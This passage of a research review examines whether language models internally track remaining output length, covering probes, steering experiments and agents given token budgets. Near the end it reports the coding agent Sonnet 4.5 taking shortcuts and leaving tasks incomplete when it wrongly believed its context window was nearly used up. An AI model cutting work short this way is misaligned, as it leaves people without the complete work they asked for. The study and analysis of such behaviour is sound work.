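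The spread is also evidence about how models stop. If a model had the same small chance of ending at every token, σ would be about as large as the average length. Shi and colleagues measured σ at about 0.15 times the average and found that the chance of stopping builds up over hundreds of tokens, so there is something for a probe to detect well before the end. This build-up does not require an internal count, though, because an answer that has worked through most of a problem is also more likely to end soon.

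Some models settle the length of their response at the start, and this can be seen without a probe. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model, fills in all the positions of its response together over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes its response to a request for two sentences on photosynthesis. After one round, the model gave nearly all the probability at every position beyond 55 to end-of-text filler, though it had not yet settled on the words. The final response had 50 tokens. An ordinary model writes one token at a time, so there are no later positions to inspect, and researchers have to look for a length estimate in its activations.

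### What the later activations add

On GSM8K, the countdown achieves most of the per-token probe's improvement over the constant baseline. The countdown's error is 26 tokens lower than the baseline's, and the probe's is seven tokens lower still. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset (Mistral was not tested on TriviaQA), the probe always beat the constant baseline. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 combinations, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five. Those five include Llama and Olmo on OpenThoughts-1k, where answers tend to be long. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that in most cases the activations contain an estimate that is revised as the answer develops.

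The countdown is a rather weak baseline for this purpose. Suppose the prompt suggests 200 tokens and the answer runs to 400. For the last 200 tokens, the countdown predicts zero tokens remaining, even though the answer is still going. A better prediction could be made from just the original estimate and the number of tokens so far, based on how much longer such answers usually continue once they have passed 200. Haviv and colleagues found that transformers readily represent token position, so the probe could gain some of its advantage in the same way, without using anything about the answer's content. A baseline that allows for answers outlasting the estimate would show how much of the seven-token advantage remains.

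The shuffled-label controls test whether a probe with so many inputs could score well without tracking r. Merzouk and colleagues trained one control on targets shuffled across a batch of answers and another on targets shuffled within each answer. The controls missed by 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe in the same run. The control shuffled within answers can still learn how long each answer is, but not where a token comes in it, so it learned to predict each answer's average remaining count. For a 200-token answer, that means guessing about 100 throughout and missing by about 50 on average.

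This control shows that total length is of little use without position. But it does not rule out a probe that subtracts the elapsed count t from a prompt-based estimate of the total length T. Since the remaining length r is T − t, a linear probe can do this if both quantities are linearly readable. A better control would shuffle the targets among different answers at the same token position. A similar shuffle, among transcripts of equal length, would test a probe for searches left.

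A related study of reasoning models has the same ambiguity. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained linear probes to predict which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 21.2 percent on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which they had kept out of training. They caution that the signal may partly reflect token position and expected length rather than progress on the problem.

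Merzouk and colleagues also trained a separate probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B. The error fell mostly in the middle third of the network, then levelled off. The probe at layer 0, where the vector holds little beyond the current token, did much worse, so the per-token signal doesn't depend only on which token the model has written. The probe that read every layer did better than any single-layer probe, which suggests that the information is spread across layers.

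### Testing a probe on different kinds of answer

A probe that has found a general representation of remaining length should also work on questions unlike the ones it was trained on. Merzouk and colleagues compared each probe on new datasets with a baseline that always predicts the new dataset's median. Probes trained on natural-language answers beat the baseline in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on counting beat it in only 2 of 28, both times when they were trained on counting up and tested on counting down.

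The probe trained on Llama's countdowns missed by only about four tokens on countdowns but by 184 on counting up, where the constant baseline missed by 118. This is probably because the number just written in a countdown equals how many numbers are left, so after "57" there are 57 more to write. A probe can do very well on countdowns by reading the current number, but this fails when the model counts up, because the numbers then rise as the remaining length falls. Merzouk and colleagues explain more generally that the prompt's number fixes the length of a counting answer, so a probe can use any direction that correlates with that number, whether or not the direction is related to length in other tasks.

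The 29 successes are encouraging but don't establish one common length direction. Most of the constant baseline's error comes from ignoring position, so a probe can beat it by tracking position on roughly the right scale. Transfer to GSM8K was particularly poor, succeeding in only two of six attempts. A probe trained on Llama's OpenThoughts answers missed by 108 tokens on GSM8K, against 70 for the constant. On MMLU-Pro, the same probe missed by 133 tokens, against 172 for the constant and 122 for a probe trained on MMLU-Pro itself, so it had learned something that transfers to some other tasks.

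A linear probe can also fail outside the range of lengths in its training data. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes a linear probe for the number of items in a list, trained on lists of 3 to 10 items. On lists of 11 to 15, its predictions levelled off at about 9.9 and never rounded to the right number. When the training data left out only one length between 11 and 14, the probe got that length right more than 70 percent of the time. The model represented the longer counts, but not along a line that the first probe could extend. The same could happen to probes for remaining length, since Merzouk and colleagues trained theirs on answers of at most 1,024 tokens.

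### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" and go back over what they have just said. More text usually follows, so a good estimate of remaining length should rise. In one example, Qwen3-4B had just written "25 years old", apparently as its final answer, and for several tokens the probe had predicted fewer than 40 tokens remaining. The prediction then rose to 71 at the full stop and to 277 at "Wait", but the model actually wrote another 802 tokens.

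Merzouk and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the effect, then tested all 55 occurrences of "Wait" in 1,287 GSM8K answers. They compared the change in the prediction at each one with the change at 100 other tokens at similar positions, in answers where the probe had been about equally accurate. The prediction rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait" and fell by an average of 0.7 at the matched tokens. It rose at 95 percent of the "Wait" tokens and 48 percent of the matched tokens. "Wait" also had the largest average jump of the 7,938 distinct tokens in these answers.

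The probe reads the activations after the model has processed "Wait", so the jump does not show that the model had planned to go back. The model may have picked the word partly by chance. Merzouk and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe might simply be responding to the word itself. If long remainders usually follow "Wait" in the training answers, a linear probe can learn to add about 70 tokens to its estimate whenever the word appears, whatever the model is about to do.

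In the chosen example, the prediction stayed between 194 and 271 for the next six tokens, so the effect was not limited to the activations at "Wait". But later tokens can attend to that word, so it could still be affecting those predictions. Researchers could learn more by comparing only occurrences of "Wait" to see whether the prediction jumps more when more of the answer is left. They could also insert the word where little work remains, for example before a trivial remark about units. The prediction should rise less than usual there if the probe reads a real estimate of the remaining work, rather than putting a fixed weight on the word.

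All 55 occurrences came from answers in the less accurate half, and 53 of them from the worst quarter, so the result is limited evidence about estimates that are otherwise good. The test also covers only one model, one dataset and one word. Llama never wrote "Wait" in its GSM8K test answers, and Qwen3-32B wrote it three times.

### Steering along the probe's direction

To find out whether the direction affects length, Merzouk and colleagues added it to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at every token while the model answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. If w is the part of the probe's weights that reads a given layer, the added vector is αw/‖w‖, so α sets its length and sign. At layer 24, the results were:

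| Strength α | Mean answer length | Answers that hit the 1,024-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 155 | 0.0% |
| −4 | 213 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 227 | 0.5% |
| +4 | 240 | 0.7% |
| +8 | 283 | 2.1% |
| +12 | 741 | 58.0% |

Between −8 and +8, length rises steadily with α, and the answers remain reasonably plausible under the unsteered model. At +12, most answers run until they hit the length cap, and some already do at +8. If the additional answers that hit the cap would otherwise have been of average length, they account for roughly a quarter of the increase in mean length.

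The other layers gave much less orderly results. At layer 8, steering by +4 shortened answers to a mean of 202 tokens, from 232 unsteered, and steering by −4 also shortened them. At layer 16, 67 percent of answers reached the cap when steered by +4. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after looking at these results.

They also did not steer with random directions, so they cannot say the effect is specific to the probe's direction. At layer 8, where both signs shortened answers, the size of the disturbance may have mattered more than its direction. At layer 24, positive and negative α had opposite effects, which is some evidence against that explanation there. They did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct.

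Even with a random control, steering would not show that the model normally uses an estimate of length, because a vector that only lowers the end token's score would also lengthen answers. Merzouk and colleagues did not remove the natural variation along the direction or swap it between runs, and they say their results don't establish that the model uses the estimate.

The direction may also track unfinished work instead of tokens. An answer with one calculation left will usually end soon, so a state that encodes the remaining work would predict r well. Asking for the same solution in a terse and a wordy style would help distinguish the two. After the same calculation, the wordy version has more tokens left but no more mathematics to do. If the probe's prediction and the model's decision to end both depended on the mathematics left rather than the tokens left, the probe would have found task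 progress that correlates with length.

### Answers that reached the cap

The software in this study stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, and the study excluded answers that reached this cap because their full length is unknown. This removed less than 0.5 percent of Llama's answers on GSM8K, but 14 to 16 percent on MATH and 31 to 37.5 percent on OpenThoughts-1k, so the results on the harder datasets describe only the model's shorter answers. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) finds that output lengths have a heavy tail of very long answers, and the exclusion removes that tail.

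The exclusion has a more basic consequence for the question of budgets. All the answers in the training and test data ended because the model produced an end token. Suppose an answer would run to 1,300 tokens if nothing interrupted it. At token 900, 400 tokens of the answer remain, but only 124 are left in the allowance. The probe never trained on such a case, so it predicts when the model will end its answer, not when the software will cut it off.

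Including the truncated answers would not have fixed this, because the prompts never mentioned the 1,024-token cap and the model had no basis for expecting it. A test for a halting forecast would have to vary both the cap and whether it is enforced, as in the test for the search agent. But a model that expects to be cut off at 200 tokens may write a shorter answer, which also lowers r. The comparison is informative when the model writes the same text under both caps, because the remaining output length is then identical. Any difference in the model's activations must then reflect the cap, the printed number or an expected interruption.

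A model can read a length limit in its prompt and still fail to fit its answer to it. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the lack of an internal representation of length. The researchers train models both to hit a target number of words and to count the words in their own past answers, which raised scores on length-following tests by an average of about 21 points. The decodable signal in Llama does not really contradict their explanation, because an estimate that misses by 37 tokens in answers averaging 227 is too rough for an exact word count, and it concerns the length that the model was going to write anyway.

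Agents add another complication because they write many separate messages. When the search agent writes its third tool call, such a probe would at best read how many tokens remain in that message, which may be 20 even if seven searches and a long report are still to come. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) forecast the remaining token use of a whole agent run, but from outside the model, using features such as tool results and the lengths of earlier calls. On a set of software tasks with GPT-5.4, their updated forecasts missed by an average of 80,000 tokens, compared with 115,000 for the best method they adapted from earlier work. They cite the study by Merzouk and colleagues but do not compare against its probe. No independent replication of that study's retraction or steering tests seems to have appeared yet.

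The target in *TokenCast* also differs from r because the remaining total treats all endings alike, whether the agent finished, failed or hit an execution limit. A probe trained on that total might predict the end of a run accurately while mixing the agent's own stopping with its being cut off. Researchers would need to label these two kinds of ending separately to learn which one the activations predicted.

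## Interventions that change when reasoning models stop

Reasoning models produce a special token to end their reasoning before they write the answer, so researchers know where to look for the decision to stop. When Merzouk and colleagues steered a non-reasoning model along the direction of their remaining-length probe, the results varied a lot between layers. Studies of reasoning models have produced larger changes in length, and one traced the effect through to the score of the end-of-reasoning token.

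### Predicting the length of the reasoning from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether a model estimates how long it will reason before it has written the first word. They used five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and the MATH dataset, which sorts mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activations at the end of the prompt. The correlation between predicted and actual lengths rose with layer depth and passed 0.8 in both small and large models.

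In one model the correlation was 0.84, so the probe accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in length (0.84² ≈ 0.71). Difficulty must account for some of this, since harder problems take longer. Sheng and colleagues don't report how well the difficulty level or the wording of the question predicts length without activations. In the study by Merzouk and colleagues, simple features of the question achieved half of the probe's improvement. Five coarse difficulty levels probably can't explain 71 percent of the variation, so the probe likely picks up finer differences between questions, but these could be finer differences in difficulty.

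### A direction from easy to hard

To find what the model might use to set the length, Sheng and colleagues averaged the activations for each difficulty level and subtracted the average for the easiest:

r_i = mean(h | level i) − mean(h | level 1), for i = 2, 3, 4, 5.

The four vectors point almost the same way, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 at the layer where they agree best and above 0.9 elsewhere. Some of this agreement arises because each vector is computed by subtracting the same average. If the five averages were scattered at random around a common centre, we would expect a cosine of about 0.5. The vectors also get longer with each level, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens, so the levels seem to lie along one line, with harder questions further out. If only the level-1 questions were unusual, perhaps because they are shorter, the cosines could also be near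 1, but the four vectors would all have about the same length.

The researchers then steered with r, the average of the four vectors. They replaced the activation h with h + λr at every layer and every token, for values of λ from −0.2 to 0.2. Even small additions accumulate in the residual stream. In a 30-layer network, adding 0.2r at each layer would total 6r by the end if the vector were the same at every layer and nothing cancelled it.

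On the mathematics tests, negative steering shortened the reasoning and positive steering lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about as long as before. The vector therefore doesn't make the model wordier in general. The appendix gives exact lengths for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The average numbers of tokens were:

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = +0.1 | λ = +0.2 |
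|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 959 | 5,659 | 7,428 | 7,902 | 7,785 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 5,251 | 6,998 | 7,876 | 8,380 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 3,910 | 6,366 | 5,927 | 5,137 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 1,613 | 5,881 | 6,810 | 7,274 |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 7,368 | 8,088 | 8,763 | 9,863 |

The largest reductions in reasoning length are the least informative, because the strong steering that produced them also damaged the model, and a damaged model may stop early for many reasons. At λ = −0.2, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 33.9 to 5.7 percent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

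QwQ-32B is a better case. When predicting the output of code, it averaged 1,682 tokens without steering, 1,054 at a steering strength of −0.2 and 2,927 at +0.2, and its accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 99.3 percent at every strength. This is decent evidence that the direction affects length in normal operation, because the model still got nearly everything right while its reasoning length varied almost threefold. However, Sheng and colleagues don't report steering with random directions of the same size, so they haven't shown how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

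The 14B model doesn't fit the pattern, because steering it in either direction shortened its reasoning on GPQA. The same happened on a code-writing test, where it averaged 7,299 tokens unsteered, 6,733 when steered at −0.2 and 6,494 at +0.2. If the vector simply controlled length, steering in opposite directions would have opposite effects on length.

### From the direction to the end-of-reasoning token

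A model keeps reasoning until the software picks the token that closes the reasoning. Let z be that token's score (logit) at some position, and let S be the sum of e^score over all other tokens. The odds of stopping there are e^z / S. If steering adds δ to z and leaves the other scores unchanged, it multiplies these odds by e^δ.

Small changes in z can have large effects because the model makes this choice repeatedly. Suppose a model can close its reasoning only at the end of a paragraph, and has a one in ten chance of doing so each time. It will write ten paragraphs on average. Lowering z by 0.69 halves the odds of closing from 1:9 to 1:18, which is a chance of one in nineteen. The average then rises to nineteen paragraphs, even though nothing in the model represents length.

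Sheng and colleagues recorded the closing token's score in their two smallest models under different steering strengths. Negative steering raised the score and positive steering lowered it. The shift was much larger than for randomly chosen tokens or for the token that ends the whole response, which may be why the final answer kept its usual length. They show these shifts only in plots, so the exact sizes are unclear.

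The vector could affect this score in several ways. What the researchers add at the last layer changes the scores almost directly. What they add at earlier layers also changes the computations of later layers and the stored activations of earlier tokens, which later tokens can attend to. Steering also affects which words the model writes, and a model that has just written "So the answer is 36" is more likely to stop than one that has written "But hold on". The experiments don't separate these effects, but researchers could do so by having the model read a fixed, unsteered transcript and adding the vector at one layer and one token at a time.

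Sheng and colleagues think the change in the closing token's score results from planning rather than causing it, because changing the score directly did not work as well. They multiplied the score by a factor γ while five models solved problems from MATH500, a 500-problem test set. With γ = 0.8, accuracy fell to nearly zero in all five models, and the 1.5B model's reasoning grew from 4,317 tokens to 16,159, close to the software's cap of 16,384. With γ = 2, four of the models hardly changed. The 7B model cut its reasoning from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but its average answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, so it may have kept working on the problem in the answer.

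Multiplying the score imitates steering poorly because the effect depends on the score's sign. It lowers a score of 30 to 24, which divides the odds of stopping by about 400, but raises a score of −10 to −8. A fairer test would add a constant to the score, chosen to match the shift from steering. If that reproduced both the lengths and the accuracy seen with steering, the direction might be little more than a bias for or against one token.

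They also report that positive steering favours words associated with second thoughts, which would suggest a deeper change in the reasoning, but the figures offer little support for this. At λ = −0.2, the value for "Alright" falls by 0.20, while that for "Wait" falls by less than a hundred-millionth, far too little to affect what the model writes.

### Difficulty or planned length

Sheng and colleagues built their direction by contrasting hard questions with easy ones, so it may simply encode how hard a question is. A model that represents a problem as hard might check its steps more often and recheck its first result, which would lengthen its reasoning even if it had not planned the length. Subtracting the direction would then make the model represent the problem as easier and stop sooner.

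As further evidence that the direction concerns length, they apply their length probe to the vector and find that it usually predicts a positive number of tokens. But they trained the probe on the same dataset, in which hard questions take longer, so a vector from easy to hard would almost inevitably score as "longer". Their formula also adds the probe's intercept, which is its prediction for an activation of zero. If the intercept were 3,000 tokens, the formula would give a positive number even for a vector that lowered the prediction by 100.

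Another experiment addresses the confound more directly. The researchers took 100 everyday questions and applied an attack that makes models reason at unnecessary length while still answering correctly. The probe predicted longer reasoning for the altered prompts even though the underlying questions were no harder, so it does not depend only on question difficulty. It may still depend on the model's estimate of how hard the whole prompt is, and the experiment did not test the steering vector.

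The two accounts make different predictions for questions where difficulty and length don't go together. Adding up 300 one-digit numbers is easy but takes many tokens, while a riddle may need one insight that is hard to find and then a single line. The activations for the sum should lie further along the direction than those for the riddle if the direction encodes planned length, and less far along if it encodes difficulty. This test only works for riddles that the model solves quickly, because a model that is stuck on a riddle will also reason at length.

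An even better test would vary the length while holding the question fixed. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to keep to a length given in its prompt. Researchers could give this model the same problem with two different lengths and check whether its activations move along the direction. They could also ask a steered model to rate the problem's difficulty. If adding the vector makes the model rate an easy sum as hard, the vector affects more than the planned length.

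*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to track how difficult a problem remains as a model works through it. It measures this difficulty at each paragraph break by the number of tokens left until the reasoning closes, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. A linear predictor estimates it well from the activations of several models. Because this measure is a rescaled count of the remaining reasoning tokens, the finding agrees with the earlier probes for remaining length but can't show that the signal is about difficulty. Tu and colleagues also had models rate their own progress after each step, from "almost solved" to "missing key insight", and the rated difficulty mostly declined. Difficulty and remaining length are hard to separate because both fall as the work gets done.

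In the decision model of the search agent, a sense that the problem is hard, or that work remains, would raise G, the gain from continuing, but would not affect the remaining allowance or the chance of a cut-off. If Sheng and colleagues' direction encodes difficulty, it is part of G, which a test for a stopping preference has to hold fixed. Anyone who claims to have found a "budget is low" direction should check that it isn't this direction with the sign reversed.

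### Fast and slow answers to the same question

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu et al., 2025) avoids the difficulty confound by comparing two answers to the same question. The researchers began with the 100 shortest and 100 longest responses that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave on MATH-500, which averaged about 260 and 24,400 tokens. The short ones mostly opened with "To" or "First", and the long ones with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the reasoning to begin with "To" shortened the 7B model's responses by a factor of 5.4 across four benchmarks and the 32B model's by a factor of 3.3. The models kept 60 and 68 percent of their original accuracy, respectively.

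The researchers collected a fast and a slow response to each of many training questions. They recorded the model's activations at the end of an opening segment of each response, took the difference within each pair, and used the main direction of variation among these differences as the steering vector. Adding the vector made responses shorter, and subtracting it made them longer and slightly more accurate.

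They compared steering with forced stopping, in which the software cuts the reasoning off and appends "Final Answer:" at a point chosen to match the length of the steered responses. At the four steering strengths that speed up reasoning, the steered models were on average 8.2 to 11.4 percentage points more accurate than this baseline. If the vector only made a model close its reasoning sooner, we would expect a smaller advantage, because the model would often stop with the work unfinished. The steered responses instead contained more direct derivations and fewer checks. They ended sooner at least partly because the model had reached its answer in fewer words.

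The contrast therefore replaces one confound with another, since fast and slow responses differ in style as well as length. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) builds a vector from just one example with a long and a short line of reasoning, and reports that the vector can both lengthen and shorten a 7B model's reasoning on GSM8K without loss of accuracy. If one example is enough, the vector more likely captures a way of writing than an estimate of how many tokens a particular problem needs.

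Style could explain some of Sheng and colleagues' results too. "Alright", the word whose value changed most in their test, is one of the two words that open the longest responses. In one example from their 32B model, the unsteered reasoning begins with "Okay" and takes 2,253 tokens to add up an alternating series, while the steered version begins with "First" and finishes in a few sentences. Applying the vector only after the opening sentence would show how much of the shortening depends on the first words. Researchers could also measure the angle between the difficulty vector and the speed vector in the same model without generating new text.

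### Shifting a model's progress at the last layer

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) looked for a representation of relative progress, p = j/N, where j is a token's position in a line of reasoning and N is the total number of tokens in it. Relative progress differs from remaining output length. A model at token 400 of 800 and one at token 1,000 of 2,000 are both halfway, but the first has 400 tokens left and the second has 1,000.

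They trained a linear probe θ to predict p from the last layer of two reasoning models, using five responses to each of 30 problems from each of two mathematics datasets. A small neural network did no better. A recurrent network that read the whole sequence of activations did better than either, but it can count tokens itself, so its smooth progress bar is weaker evidence about the model under study. The linear probe's error stayed low for both short and long reasoning, which is some evidence that it doesn't just read the token's position. Its estimate also fell when a model started to solve a problem again by another method. On average, the estimate dropped at words like "wait" and "hmm" and rose at "right" and "so", much as the remaining-length probe's estimate jumped at "Wait".

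To test whether models use this signal, Eisenstadt and colleagues added a multiple of θ to the last layer's activation at each token:

h_new = h + αθ.

This raises the probe's reading by α‖θ‖², so the model appears to be further along. With α = 100, the reasoning generally got shorter. The effect was clearest for the 32B model on 420 problems from Math500, with the software cutting off each response at one of three caps:

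| Token cap | Finished, α = 0 | Finished, α = 100 | Correct, α = 0 | Correct, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 28 | 94 | 36 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 101 | 167 | 154 | 201 |
| 2,048 | 245 | 268 | 278 | 284 |

An unfinished response can still be correct, because the models often give their answer before they end their reasoning. Most of the gain comes from fitting more answers under a tight cap. At 2,048 tokens, asking the model to be concise helped more than the shift did, with 316 correct answers. For the 8B model at that cap, the shift left the number of finished responses at 273 and reduced the number of correct responses from 112 to 102.

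The design of the intervention doesn't support Eisenstadt and colleagues' conclusion that the progress vector is an active control signal in the model's computation. They chose the last layer so that the shift would not alter the activations that later tokens attend to, but this leaves no later layer that could use the shifted estimate. The model computes the score of token i roughly as u_i·h, where u_i is that token's output vector, so the shift adds α(u_i·θ) to the score. Leaving aside a rescaling step, this amount is the same at every position and for every question, so the intervention is equivalent to giving each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty.

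Such a list would shorten the reasoning if it favoured words common near the end and penalised words that lead to more checking, whether or not the model uses an estimate of its progress. Four pairs of responses printed in the paper are consistent with this explanation. All four unsteered responses begin with "Okay", while three of the steered ones open directly with the problem, two of them with "To". To test whether the model itself uses a progress signal, researchers would have to change that signal in a middle layer, where later layers could respond to it. They could also compute the bonus for the end-of-reasoning token with a single dot product. This would show whether the shift affects stopping directly or mainly by changing the other words.

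### Reading the signal and acting on it from outside

In other methods, external software uses the model's internal signals to decide when to shorten the reasoning and save tokens. DyCon checks its estimate of the remaining reasoning at each paragraph break and, when the estimate is low, lowers the scores of words that introduce a recheck. On GSM8K, this cut the 7B model's output from 1,214 tokens to 880 and left accuracy about the same (90.6 percent before, 91.1 percent after). Such results show that the activations contain information useful for deciding when to stop, and that discouraging a few words of doubt is enough to end the reasoning sooner. They leave open whether the model uses that information to decide when to stop without the software.

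There is reason to doubt that models use it well. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut completed reasoning traces at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3 percent of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its maximum. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy was on average 9 percentage points below that maximum. Because the maximum is the best of many noisy estimates, this overstates the drop somewhat, but the share of tokens after the maximum is large in every model, from 41 percent in GPT-OSS-20B to 74 percent in the larger of two Qwen3 models.

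So the point at which these models stop reasoning doesn't closely follow the value of further work, at least as measured by the chance of a correct answer. A model may keep searching with nothing left to gain, or stop when another search would help, because it judges poorly whether the work is finished. Researchers who set the value of further work through the prompt in budget experiments therefore can't assume that the model's own estimate matches.

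### Tool calls decided before the reasoning

An agent must also choose between making another tool call and answering, and it may make this choice earlier than its written reasoning suggests. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models requests and a list of tools, some of which did not fit the request. A linear probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. For both models on both benchmarks, the probe scored a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one more than 90 percent of the time. Its predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end.

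A model is unlikely to call a tool when none suits the request, so the prompt is a strong clue to whether it will call one. In one of the two benchmarks, the requests with a suitable tool and those without one come from separate collections. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the type of request, even if the model has not yet decided whether to call a tool.

But Esakkiraja and colleagues did intervene. They subtracted the average activation before no-call responses from the average before calls, and added or subtracted the resulting vector during generation. Each cell below gives the share of 100 test cases in which the strongest steering reversed the model's choice:

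| Model | Benchmark | Call to no call | No call to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a choice, which is a better control than the studies of reasoning length provide. The reasoning often adapted to the imposed choice. When a user asked to hear a song and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered Qwen model wrote that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning justified setting the volume to 100.

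Steering also tended to lengthen the reasoning, even when the model kept its original choice. In the When2Call cases where Qwen was steered against calling a tool but still called one, its average reasoning length rose from 208 to 477 tokens. Longer reasoning after an intervention may therefore reflect a conflict that the intervention caused, rather than a change in any estimate of length.

The title suggests that the model decides first and reasons afterwards. The probe results are consistent with this, but the steering experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model reasoned and chose. The vector may have changed the final choice directly. Adding it only at the end of the prompt would show whether an early tendency is enough to determine the outcome.

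To find out why the search agent stopped, a researcher should therefore look at its activations before it starts to reason about its next step, as well as when it chooses. But a vector for "call a tool" represents only the decision, so adding it would make the agent search again whatever its reason for stopping.

### Adding the missing limit

The steering experiments are fair evidence that a reasoning model's activations contain something that affects when it stops. QwQ-32B is the best example, because steering lengthened and shortened its reasoning while its answers stayed good. It is still unclear whether this something is a planned length, an estimate of difficulty or a style of writing.

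The software in these experiments capped the models' output, at 16,384 tokens in Sheng and colleagues' study and as few as 256 in Eisenstadt and colleagues', but the prompts never mentioned the cap. The models had no stated limit to track, so when they stopped depended only on the task and their own tendencies.

One simple extension is to give QwQ-32B the same problem with a stated limit of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens and measure where its activations fall along Sheng and colleagues' direction before it starts to reason. If the tighter limit moves them towards "short", researchers could then vary whether the software enforces it. If the shift disappears when the model believes nothing will happen at 2,000 tokens, that would point to a halting forecast, whereas a shift that persists would fit pacing, a stopping preference or a stopping habit. The model might also finish within 2,000 tokens without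 any shift along this direction. In that case the budget must affect the end-of-reasoning token by another route, and researchers would need to look for it outside the directions found so far.

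## How agents behave when told what they have left

The prompts in the steering experiments never mentioned a limit, but many agents are told of one, and this can affect when they stop. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes its own experience with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). It found that the model began to wrap up its work as it approached the end of its context window, the total amount of text it can work with at once.

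### An agent that wrapped up too early

Sonnet 4.5 summarised its progress and hurried to finish as it approached the supposed end of its context window, taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The term describes the behaviour, not whether a low budget triggers anything like the "desperate" activation that researchers have recorded in a coding session.

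Cognition first tried to override the behaviour with instructions at the start of the conversation. These weren't enough, so it added reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. What worked well was switching on Anthropic's test version of the model, which had a window of one million tokens, and capping use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally.

Suppose a session has used 150,000 tokens. With the standard window of 200,000, the model has 50,000 left. With the larger window, it appears to have 850,000 left, although Cognition's cap still leaves only 50,000. The tokens used and the real allowance are the same in both cases, so if the number of tokens used had caused the early wrap-up, the larger window should have made no difference. That it did make a difference suggests the model wrapped up early because of the limit it believed it had.

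But Cognition was fixing a product, not running an experiment. It doesn't report how many sessions it compared, how often the agent stopped early or whether the tasks were the same. It was also changing its prompts, which could account for some of the improvement. Even if the larger window caused the change, the comparison doesn't show whether the agent responded to the number of tokens left or the share left, because the number rose from 50,000 to 850,000 while the share rose from 25 to 85 percent.

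### What the server shows the model

According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the server gives Sonnet 4.5 its total context window size at the start of the conversation and adds the updated usage after each tool call. That total was normally 200,000 tokens, but one million in the long-window version. Cognition's trick therefore probably changed a number in the model's context. After 150,000 tokens, the usage update would have shown 850,000 remaining instead of 50,000.

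Although Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* calls this feature "built-in context awareness", good budgeting with it does not imply an internal count, because the model can read the visible counter from the text at every step. The same applies to most of the studies below, because their agents can see how much they have used or how much is left.

Cognition observed that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that these wrong estimates were very precise. This is harder to explain if the model was only reading the printed figure. That figure changes only after a tool call, so the model may have overestimated what it had used since the last update. It may instead have set aside some tokens for its final answer, or kept an internal tally that counted too many tokens. One test would be to ask for an estimate immediately after an update,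 when the model could get the right answer by copying the printed figure. If the estimate were still too low, that would be better evidence of a separate tally.

The early wrap-up is consistent with a forecast of when the run will halt. Anthropic's server stops the response at the end of the context window, so an agent that expects to lose unfinished work has reason to finish early and to save notes. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes to files near the end of its window, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

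Pacing would explain why the model ran many tool calls in parallel early in the context window and became more cautious near the limit. A stopping habit would also fit the evidence, because a low figure for remaining context could directly trigger a closing summary. That might explain why the instructions had so little effect. However, Cognition doesn't quote them, so we can't tell whether they gave the model any reason to expect more context.

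A stopping preference is a less natural explanation. In the decision model, the dislike of an overrun matters only when the next step would cross the limit, and this agent stopped with room to spare. For the preference to explain the stop, the agent would have had to believe that the next step wouldn't fit in the remaining space. The agent also could not run past the end of its window, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it would have chosen to.

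Anthropic says it trained the model to use the displayed count to keep working until the very end. If so, the early wrap-up was unintended.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's engineers encountered the same problem when they built software for coding sessions that last several hours. Compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so the agent can continue, wasn't enough with Sonnet 4.5. They had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one.

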